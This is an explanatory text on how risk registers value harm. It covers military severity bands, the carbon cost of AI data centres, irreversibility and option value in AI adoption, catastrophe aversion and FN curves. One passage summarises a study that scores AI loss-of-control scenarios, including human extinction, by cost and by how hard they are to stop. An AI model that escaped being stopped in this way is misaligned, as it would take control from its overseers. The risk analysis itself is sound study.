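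Replacement cost can also differ greatly from value, which is a problem for a register. A marsh that is cheap to replant would get a low score even if people cared about it a great deal. The method also cannot be used for something irreplaceable, such as an extinct species, so irreversible losses of that kind need separate treatment.

### Ranking damage in words

Many registers use neither method and instead describe levels of damage in words. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for finding and reducing hazards in military equipment and software, has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms in that row.

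| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
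| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023 with *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, the current version. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2024 presentation, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega link the amendment to the department's plan for reducing harm to civilians. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that the department had not yet decided whether to revise it.

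The words are quick to apply, but they hide large judgements. Under the 2012 table, one death, a $10 million loss and the permanent destruction of a habitat all belong in category 1. The monetary threshold happens to be close to the US Department of Transportation's $9.1 million value of a statistical life for 2012. But the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), suggested a threshold of only $1 million for the category that included a single death. Prices rose by about a third between the two editions, so inflation explains little of the tenfold increase.

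The environmental column has no such number to check. Two assessors could disagree over whether the loss of 100 acres of marsh is "significant" or "moderate", and the table has no category for an impact that is moderate but irreversible. The 2000 edition tied its top category to damage that violated a law or regulation, which was easier to verify but excluded lawful destruction.

The standard's definition of monetary loss includes environmental cleanup and liabilities, so restoration costs can also set the category. The damage to the marsh would be category 2 at $3.4 million. If planting cost $300,000 an acre, the total would be $10.2 million and the same reversible damage would be category 1, the same category as a death.

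### Environmental damage from AI

All three approaches can value the damage from a chemical leak caused by an AI error, because the leak is a single event with a place, a date and an identifiable loss. Reports of such events seem to be rare. An earlier version of the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which scores reported AI incidents for several kinds of harm, had only one incident whose direct environmental damage was worse than negligible.

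That count leaves out the most predictable damage. Data centres use electricity and often water in normal operation. The military standard does cover harm from planned events, but a likelihood score is of little use for something that happens every day.

The severity score is no better, because it depends on how much of the activity the register owner puts in one entry. A rate per unit, such as the social cost of carbon, avoids this problem. The social cost of carbon is the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, converted to its value today. To calculate it, economists model the world's climate and economy with and without some extra emissions, discount the difference in damage for each year, add up the results, and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

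In 2023, the EPA estimated the social cost of carbon at about $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020, or $120 or $340 with different discount rates. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year, using electricity that causes 0.3 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, would emit about 263,000 tonnes a year. At $190 a tonne, that would do about $50 million of damage a year (£38 million at $1.30 to the pound). The other two estimates give $32 million and $89 million.

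On the economic bands of the UK's National Risk Register, one month of those emissions would be level 1, a year level 2 and ten years level 3. A hundred such data centres would reach level 4 in a year. The damage per tonne is the same in each case, and the level changes only because the entry covers more time or more data centres. A register owner who records the cost as £38 million a year per data centre can add up data centres and years without choosing a level. Over five years, one data centre would do about £190 million of damage, more than the £120 million expected loss from the hypothetical bank fraud.

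A rate per tonne suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released, and one company's emissions are too small to change that damage noticeably. Much of the projected damage consists of deaths, so the social cost of carbon depends partly on the VSL, which is also a rate for small changes. The social cost of carbon is therefore subject to the same disputes over income and discounting, and the $50 million is less certain than a power bill. The owner should count only the emissions that AI adds, because some of the computing might have happened anyway.

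Rates for water use should be local, because a million cubic metres taken from a large river in a wet region may do almost no harm, while the same amount taken from a shrinking aquifer could leave farms short. Even a local rate is not enough if the extra demand would make a town's wells run dry. That would be a discrete event with a likelihood and a consequence, so it could have its own entry in the register, while routine water use stays on a yearly rate.

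## What makes a harm irreversible, and how much that adds

A harm is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only at prohibitive cost, within the period that matters to the decision. Extinction is an example, because nobody can bring back an extinct species. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose a leak destroys 100 acres of marsh, and the company responsible could restore 80 acres within ten years but would need two centuries to restore the other 20. For a decision with a 30-year horizon, a fifth of the damage is irreversible.

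In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working cannot get that afternoon back. Calling a harm "irreversible" in a register is therefore of little use unless the owner also records how long recovery would take, what it would cost and how complete it would be.

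### Five hard cases

Irreversibility is distinct from severity, persistence and irreplaceability, though easy to confuse with them. Severity is how bad a harm is. The extinction of an obscure snail is irreversible, but it may not be severe if few people would pay to prevent it. Persistence is how long a harm lasts. Soil pollution that could be reversed by a one-year cleanup can last 50 years if nobody pays for the cleanup. Something is irreplaceable if no substitute would do as well. A burnt banknote cannot be restored, but it can be replaced by another that is just as useful.

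No amount of money can reverse a death, and the person who died is irreplaceable to their family. The value of a statistical life already includes this, since people who pay to reduce their risk of dying know that death is permanent.

An extinct species is also gone for good, but how much people lose depends on why they valued it. If an insect species dies out and another insect pollinates the same crops, farmers may lose very little, while people who valued the species for its own sake lose all of it.

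A leak of personal data is irreversible because nobody can show that every copy has been deleted, but the harm that follows may be reversible. For example, a bank can replace a leaked card number within days, although a leaked medical history can't be replaced.

Once people have downloaded a model's released weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), the developer can't recall the copies. The release is irreversible, but it might never cause serious harm, or the danger might fade as defences improve. A register with only one box for "irreversible" doesn't separate the irreversible act from the uncertain harm.

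An entrenched regime is the opposite case. Regimes do fall, so the harm is reversible in principle. But a government that uses AI to watch its opponents controls the means of removing it. Recovery might take 40 years or a civil war, so the harm could be irreversible in practice for most adults living under the regime.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out why irreversibility matters to decisions by studying wilderness preservation. A government that leaves a valley undammed can still build a dam if it later learns that people would value one more, but a government that builds the dam can't go back if it learns the opposite. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that this asymmetry gives waiting an extra value, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. The OECD defines this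 extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a health service is considering an AI triage system. Adopting it now would bring £10 million of benefit in the first year. After that, the system would be equally likely to bring another £40 million of benefit or do £60 million of harm. If the service waits a year, it will find out which.

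| Choice | First year | Later, if the system is good | Later, if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | £10m | £40m | −£60m | £0 |
| Adopt now, withdraw if harmful | £10m | £40m | £0 | £30m |
| Wait, learn, then decide | £0 | £40m | £0 | £20m |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

In the last row, the service would never adopt the system, because its later value is −£10 million on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, £20 million. In symbols, if *q* is the chance of harm, *G* the later gain and *L* the later loss, it is

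(1 − *q*)*G* − max[0, (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*].

An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would value both adopting now and waiting at zero. Including the chance to learn makes waiting worth £20 million more than adopting now.

The table also shows that the cost of irreversibility depends on what else the service could do, even though the harm is £60 million in both cases. If the service has to adopt now or never, irreversibility costs it £30 million, because an option worth £30 million becomes worth nothing. If it can wait, it loses only £10 million, the difference between £30 million and £20 million.

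Waiting isn't always best when the quasi-option value is positive. If the first-year benefit were £35 million, adopting now would be worth £25 million even if it couldn't be reversed, which is more than waiting would be worth. If the benefit were £25 million, adopting now would be worth £15 million, £5 million less than waiting. The information would then be worth £5 million to the decision as a whole, although the quasi-option value would still be £20 million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes these two quantities.

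### When the argument fails

Waiting is worth £20 million only because the service is certain to learn whether the system is harmful. If a year of testing would instead expose a harmful system with probability λ, and would never wrongly flag a good one, waiting is worth £(30λ − 10) million, or zero if that is negative. A test that catches half of harmful systems makes waiting worth £5 million, and one that catches a third or fewer makes it worth nothing. An argument for waiting until more is known is therefore weak unless the person making it can name the test.

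Inaction can also cause irreversible harm. For example, patients might die during the year of waiting because the old triage system is worse. If the delay did £25 million of such harm, on top of the benefit forgone, waiting would be worth −£5 million and adopting now would be better. Sunstein makes the same point about oil drilling in Alaska, where a five-year delay means the oil is not available when it otherwise would have been.

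The prospect of learning can even justify less caution now. Suppose a £60 million harm has a 50% chance of occurring, and a safeguard that would prevent it completely costs £5 million today or £8 million next year. If nobody will know more by next year, it is better to buy the safeguard today. If it will be clear by then whether the harm is coming, it is better to wait and pay the £8 million only if it is, at an expected cost of £4 million.

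Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information doesn't always justify keeping more flexibility today; it depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that even a simple model of global warming can fail to meet Epstein's conditions. Emissions are hard to take back, but a society that expects to learn more may be able to make deeper cuts later. The Arrow-Fisher result is strongest for an all-or-nothing choice, and Hanemann found that some conclusions change when development can be partial, as most AI deployment is.

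### Sunstein's two principles

Environmental law often treats irreversible harm as special. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) develops this idea into two principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

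The first principle supports what he calls an irreversibility premium, meaning that society should spend more on precautions that keep choices open. Keeping choices open can mean acting before the evidence is complete. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so cutting emissions early may preserve more flexibility than waiting.

In the 2008 paper, Sunstein also calls a loss irreversible when it is different in kind from anything offered in exchange. He thinks option value suits climate change and this second meaning suits the extinction of species. People can trade a species against other things, without treating it as infinitely valuable, and still think that a sum of money misdescribes the loss. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a register owner a number to enter. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) adds the practical difficulty that outsiders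 may never know whether a remedy was enough.

Some critics think Sunstein asks for too little precaution. A reviewer in the magazine America credits him with clarifying the precautionary principle but objects that his answer to supposed public irrationality is paternalistic. According to the reviewer, Sunstein reserves precaution for potentially catastrophic pollution and uses cost-benefit analysis to correct people's other fears. Many AI harms, such as repeated errors in benefit decisions, would then get cost-benefit analysis rather than precaution.

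The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* disputes the broader claim that every choice has equivalent risks on both sides. Its example is offshore drilling, which energy conservation could partly replace with no appreciable risk. The objection is fair against anyone who says only that "inaction is risky too." It doesn't refute Sunstein's point about delay, since someone still has to compare the risks on each side, though one of them may turn out to be very small.

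### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. A sector should adopt when

gain from using the technology now > *μλη* × lasting loss,

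where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't go back. The lasting loss includes both future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% a year and *η* is 50%, so the gain in a year must exceed 0.5% of the lasting loss. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so after 20 such years *μ* has fallen to about 8% and the gain need only exceed about 0.2% of the loss. Damage in affected sectors ranges from one to five times their output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have adopted it after 20 years and 78% after 40.

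Raising the growth rate by 1.8 percentage points delays full adoption further, from about 40 years to almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, so faster growth also means larger losses. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so waiting a few years loses relatively little. When damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

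These dates depend on inputs that nobody knows well. The 20% is double a 10% survey estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and the 50% is an assumption. The more useful result is that firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence of harm arrives with time, however many sectors have adopted AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only through use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with having no chance to learn. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

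| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the lab, over time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, any harm costs 3 a period, and the second period counts for 90% of the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If adoption is reversible and reveals the truth, the limit rises to 49%, because the planner can accept an expected loss now for information that will be useful later. (The formula printed in the manuscript gives a higher limit, but it has a sign error.)

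The disagreement is older than AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information would arrive independently of development. This assumption changes the result in the triage example. If adopting the system in a fraction *x* of hospitals exposes any harm with probability *x* (Gans's rule), and adoption cannot be reversed, the service learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth nothing. The best choice is then to start in two-thirds of hospitals, which is worth about £3.3 million, compared with £20 million when the service could learn by waiting. If a pilot in a tenth of hospitals were certain to expose the harm, the pilot would be worth £18 million.

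Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Acemoglu and Lensman also reasonably argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, although they leave learning from early adoption for future work. But Gans is right that lab testing mostly finds direct effects. It won't show how students change their study habits when every classmate has a chatbot, or how a new feed algorithm changes behaviour across a whole country. For these indirect harms, a pilot is useful only if it is large enough for the effect to appear.

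In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. Society learns both from scaling up the technology, which can't be reversed, and from waiting, which delays the benefits. In their model, the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator uses what it has learned to cap how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator chooses the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself.

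They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one that the regulator would still want to follow later. The proof is useful because regulators rarely know what a developer knows. But it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale, enforce a hard cap and work out its own best path, all of which are difficult in practice.

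### Irremediable harm to people

Human-rights assessors use a version of the test that needs no money values. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies to judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the impact is, and scope is how many people it affects. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as the one they were in before.

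Suppose an AI system wrongly stops housing benefit for 500 families. The government can remedy the lost money by repaying it with interest, but it can't fully make up for an eviction that led a child to change schools or a parent to lose custody. The scope is 500 families for the lost money but perhaps 20 for the lasting harm, and a single severity score for the whole incident would not show that difference.

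The test differs slightly from irreversibility because compensation can count as a remedy. Fraud victims never get the same banknotes back, but a full refund may leave them no worse off. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reason for keeping options open, but it doesn't require putting a price on those options.

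The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, a non-binding guide that its AI committee adopted in 2024, applies this approach to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of each possible impact as well as its probability. Considering these factors separately lets them flag a permanent harm to a few people that they would otherwise overlook in favour of a large but temporary disruption.

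The *Risk consequence guidance table* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which officials use to assess AI projects, has five consequence levels. For access to public services, "minor" covers limited, reversible problems and "severe" covers widespread, irreversible ones, so it is unclear, based on the examples, which level applies to an error that permanently harms three people. In the privacy row's example of a minor breach, officials quickly secure the data, which prevents further leaks but can't recall copies that others already have.

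### Plotting severity against persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed loss-of-control scenarios on two separate axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

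They then used that cost to place each scenario on both axes. They reason that worse events cost more, and so do events that take longer to stop. They cite evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions, and acknowledge that severity and persistence may not always match. But because each scenario has the same score on both axes, all 12 lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information.

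The scores run from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point means a cost about 40% higher, and a score of 50 is only about $23 million. The twelve scenarios range from $30 billion, which scores 71, to the top of the scale. Stix and colleagues call anything below $1.4 billion a "deviation" rather than a loss of control, a threshold they took from a 2011 US risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Eight scenarios fall in their middle category, "bounded" loss of control. The other four involve human extinction, the extreme case of irreversible harm because nobody is left to recover.

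Suppose one AI failure disrupts power supplies for six months at a cost of $100 billion, after which the economy recovers fully. Another kills about 7,000 people in a day, a loss that also comes to $100 billion at the US value of a statistical life. The plot would put both at the same point, although the first harm is persistent but reversible and the second happens quickly but is permanent.

Better estimates would not completely solve this problem, because Stix and colleagues define persistence as the difficulty of stopping a harm, not of repairing it. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down. They also exclude gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain. A cost estimate would measure that harm poorly anyway, because the economy could keep growing under an entrenched regime that its citizens could no longer remove.

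### A multiplier, a column or a veto

Multiplying the severity score of every irreversible harm by a fixed factor, such as two, would often count permanence twice. The value of a statistical life already reflects the permanence of death, and a restoration estimate already includes years of lost habitat. The right adjustment also depends on the alternatives. In the triage example, irreversibility cost £30 million when the health service had to decide at once and £10 million when it could wait, although the harm was the same. The multiplier in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is easier to defend than a fixed factor because *η* is the probability of being unable to go back.

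A veto on irreversible harm would forbid too much, because hospitals and roads cause some deaths, and closing them would too. A veto makes more sense for a particular act when a short delay has little downside and could provide a lot of information. An example is releasing model weights before a test that will finish next month.

A separate column for irreversibility is the best default. It should state how long recovery would take, what it would cost and what would remain lost. It should separately state whether anyone could stop the harm and withdraw the system. For a decision that would close off options, the owner should add what they expect to learn by waiting, by when, and what would be lost by delaying. The US National Environmental Policy Act similarly requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a project involves, and courts have insisted that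 agencies prepare the analysis before making the commitment.

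## Whether many deaths at once count for more

At HSE's value for a death, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, at a total of about £2.3 billion. Many people still think the single accident is worse, and Dutch officials built that view into a safety criterion for chemical plants.

Economists call this view catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as a preference for the less spread-out of two risks with the same expected number of deaths. A common way to model it is to count an event that kills *d* people as *d*^γ separate deaths. If γ is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters, which is how cost-benefit analysis normally works. If γ is 2, 1,000 deaths in one event count as much as a million separate deaths. Some people's choices imply a γ below 1, which is called catastrophe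 acceptance. Rheinberger estimated a γ of 0.84 from a survey about road accidents, at which 1,000 deaths in one event count as about 330 separate deaths.

### FN curves and limit lines

An FN curve shows how often events kill *N* or more people, for each *N*. Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident. One kills 1 person and has a 1 in 100 chance each year, another kills 10 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the last kills 100 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. At *N* = 1, the curve's height is the sum of all three frequencies, 0.0111 a year. From 2 to 10 deaths it is 0.0011, and from 11 to 100 it is 0.0001. Adding up the heights at every whole number gives the expected deaths, 0.0111 + (9 × 0.0011) + (90 × 0.0001) = 0.03 a year.

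Regulators can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the plant's curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the usual formula:

frequency of *N* or more deaths ≤ *C* ÷ *N*^α,

where *C* is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death. Both axes are logarithmic, so the line is straight and α is how steeply it falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer.

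The slope α determines how many expected deaths a year the limit allows. A plant with only one kind of accident, which kills *N* people, is allowed at most *N* × *C*/*N*^α. With a slope of 1, that is *C* whatever the size of the accident, so the limit is neutral. With a slope of 2, it is *C*/*N*, so the plant is allowed fewer expected deaths the more people the accident would kill.

### The British and Dutch limits

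*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the British regulator HSE, proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This gives a single point, which the table extends into a line by assuming a slope of 1, making *C* 0.01. The Dutch line has a slope of 2 and a *C* of 0.001.

| Deaths | British limit per year (slope of 1 assumed) | Dutch limit per year |
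|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At 50 deaths, where the comparison doesn't depend on the assumed slope, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than HSE's. Some of that gap comes from how officials use the two limits. HSE would normally rule out a risk above its limit, and it expects companies to keep reducing risks below the limit as far as is reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities can accept a risk above their limit if they give reasons, so a strict limit constrains them less.

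HSE based its figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush. An AI regulator would have even less reason to use the figure than a regulator of dams or crowds.

HSE's guidance for major hazard sites is also mixed on how much these risks should matter. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the only concern is how many people an accident could kill, rather than the risk to any one person. But *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that the test of whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect large numbers of people "being killed in one go".

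A more basic flaw of limit lines is that a plant fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, however low the rest of the curve is. Suppose one plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve lies exactly on the British line. It passes, with 0.075 expected deaths a year. At another plant, the only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people and has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening each year. That plant fails, although it has only a sixth as many expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such criteria lack a good theoretical foundation, and examples like this support them.

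### Extra harm and extra weight

One large accident is likely to do more damage than many small ones that kill as many people in total. If 1,000 people from one town die, the school and the main employer may close, and few people are left to look after the bereaved. A hospital that could easily treat one casualty a day can't treat 1,000 in an afternoon. Frightened people may stop using a service that is safer than the alternatives. Institutions can fail too. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, so the threat of being sued gives people little incentive to prevent that kind of disaster.

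These are all further consequences, so a register owner can record them directly. Suppose an accident kills 1,000 people, 150 other patients die because the hospitals are full, and the local economy loses £300 million. At HSE's value per death, the total is £2.9 billion, 28% more than for 1,000 separate deaths. If the owner then doubled the value of each death because large accidents overwhelm hospitals, they would count the same harm twice. The UK's National Risk Register already scores public outrage and disruption to essential services separately from deaths, so adding a premium for many deaths at once would risk the same double counting.

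Recording these consequences directly also shows when deaths together do less harm than deaths apart. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of the four available aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each person has a 25% chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that all four die, leaving none of them to grieve.

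A premium on the deaths themselves requires a stronger claim, that 1,000 deaths in one event are worse than 1,000 separate deaths even after the owner has recorded every further consequence. Rheinberger and Treich note a common objection to rules of this kind, that the value of a policy can depend on people it doesn't affect. With a γ of 2, reducing the toll of an accident from 1,000 to 999 is worth 1,999 times as much as preventing an accident that kills one person (1,000² − 999² = 1,999). It is hard to see why one person's survival should matter so much more because 999 others died.

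The destruction of a whole people is worse than the sum of its deaths because their language and way of life are also lost. That loss is a further consequence, which an event that killed the same number of people scattered around the world would not cause.

Sunstein's argument for giving catastrophes priority also seems to rest mainly on consequences beyond the deaths themselves. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certainty that 200 people die. Both have 200 expected deaths, but he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. The country would also lose most of its government, industry and medical care, so his conclusion doesn't require giving each death more weight when many people die at once.

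### Keeney's conflict

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. The table shows three lotteries, or sets of possible outcomes, for a group of 100 people. Each has one expected death.

| Lottery | Risk to each person | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | More than one dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 100% for one person, none for the rest | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 1% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 26.4% |
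| Shared fate | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% (all 100) |

A catastrophe-averse person would choose the named victim over independent risks, because that rules out a second death, while someone who wants to spread risk equally would choose the independent risks. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that this conflict is general. People who judge lotteries only by the number of deaths and always prefer to equalise independent risks must be catastrophe accepting.

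The reason is easiest to see with two people whose independent risks of dying are *p* and *q*. The chance that both die is *pq*, and the chance that exactly one dies is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Making the risks more equal without changing their sum raises *pq*. For example, changing the risks from 20% and 0% to 10% each raises the chance of two deaths from 0% to 1% and the chance of no deaths from 80% to 81%, and lowers the chance of exactly one death from 20% to 18%. Anyone who always prefers the equal risks must therefore prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death.

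The result depends on the risks being independent. If someone picked one victim at random from the 100 people, each person would have a 1% risk and there would still be exactly one death, which would satisfy both goals. Hazards rarely work like that, but the example shows that the conflict comes from how the risks are related as well as how large they are.

*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes fairness as equal risks before an event from fairness as equal outcomes after it. Shared fate is the fairest lottery in both senses, since everyone has the same risk and either all survive or all die, but it is also the most catastrophic. A person who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer the lottery that a catastrophe-averse person would like least.

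### What people prefer in surveys

Regulators would have a democratic reason to give extra weight to deaths in large accidents if the public found them less acceptable than deaths in small ones. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, larger ones, but most later surveys found the opposite.

London Underground commissioned research on how to value safety after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In 1994, researchers asked 222 members of the public whether 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than 25–30 deaths in separate accidents. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that 20% agreed and 67% disagreed. Respondents were then asked to choose between two schemes that would prevent the same number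 of deaths: 46% chose the one that would prevent small accidents, 23% chose the one that would prevent large accidents, and 31% thought the schemes equally good.

Respondents who preferred one scheme also said how many deaths in small accidents would make the two equally good. On average, their answers made a death in a large accident worth 0.98 times a death in a small one. The researchers later decided that averaging ratios was a mistake. If half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio of A to B is 1.25, and so is the average ratio of B to A. A method without this problem reduced the result to 0.79.

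Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that people would pay more for safety on the Underground than on the roads. But the difference came from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility, and apparently not at all from the possibility of large accidents. British Rail had relied on experts instead. In 1994 it adopted a value of £2 million per death, 2.8 times the road value, for risks that affected many passengers who had little control. Catastrophic potential was only one of the six factors covered by the experts' multiplier.

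Some respondents to the Underground questions doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, because the causes are unique and unpredictable. That doubt is a reason to prefer the other scheme even if a large accident would be worse, so the answers don't purely measure how bad people think large accidents are.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys about deaths, of which 13 show catastrophe acceptance, 3 show aversion and 3 are mixed. Several of the 13 probably measure something other than attitudes to catastrophe. In one study, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll more variable, with a standard deviation of 3 deaths instead of 2.96. The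 difference is so small that the respondents almost certainly chose equal risks because they seemed fairer.

Small changes to a question can also reverse the answer. In Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group to an independent risk for each member. Rheinberger and Treich put the figure at 100 of 118 people, but in a later study 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain, but when it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% gambled on saving everyone.

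The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues suggest that large tolls cause no extra concern because of "psychophysical numbing". People react less to each additional death as the number grows, much as they barely notice one more candle in a bright room. The deaths of 1,000 people may then feel less than ten times as bad as the deaths of 100. But this is a limit on people's emotions that few would defend as a principle. The surveys therefore give little support for counting each death in a large accident for either more or less. Most of them also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and none involves a real decision.

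### Many copies of one AI system

A developer can sell the same AI model to thousands of customers, so one fault can cause failures for all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same triage model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 10 patients. The failures could be independent, for example because local staff set up the system wrongly, or they could all come from a single faulty update.

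| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any deaths in a year | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of deaths per year | 10 | 316 |

Each hospital's register would have the same entry in both cases, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 deaths. Only someone who looks across the hospitals, such as the developer or a national regulator, can see that the failures are connected. They should give the shared failure its own entry, with a consequence of 10,000 deaths. Even if the shared fault accounted for only a tenth of each hospital's risk, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths.

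Limits set for separate chemical plants would be too lenient for AI systems that can all fail together. TU Delft shows that the Dutch limit for a single installation matches a national limit on expected deaths plus three standard deviations, shared among 1,000 independent installations. The standard deviation of the national death toll grows with the square root of the number of installations if they fail independently, but in proportion to the number if they all fail together. For 1,000 installations, failing together makes it about 32 times as large. Because the tolerable frequency depends on the square of the standard deviation, the limit for each installation would have to be about 1,000 times stricter.

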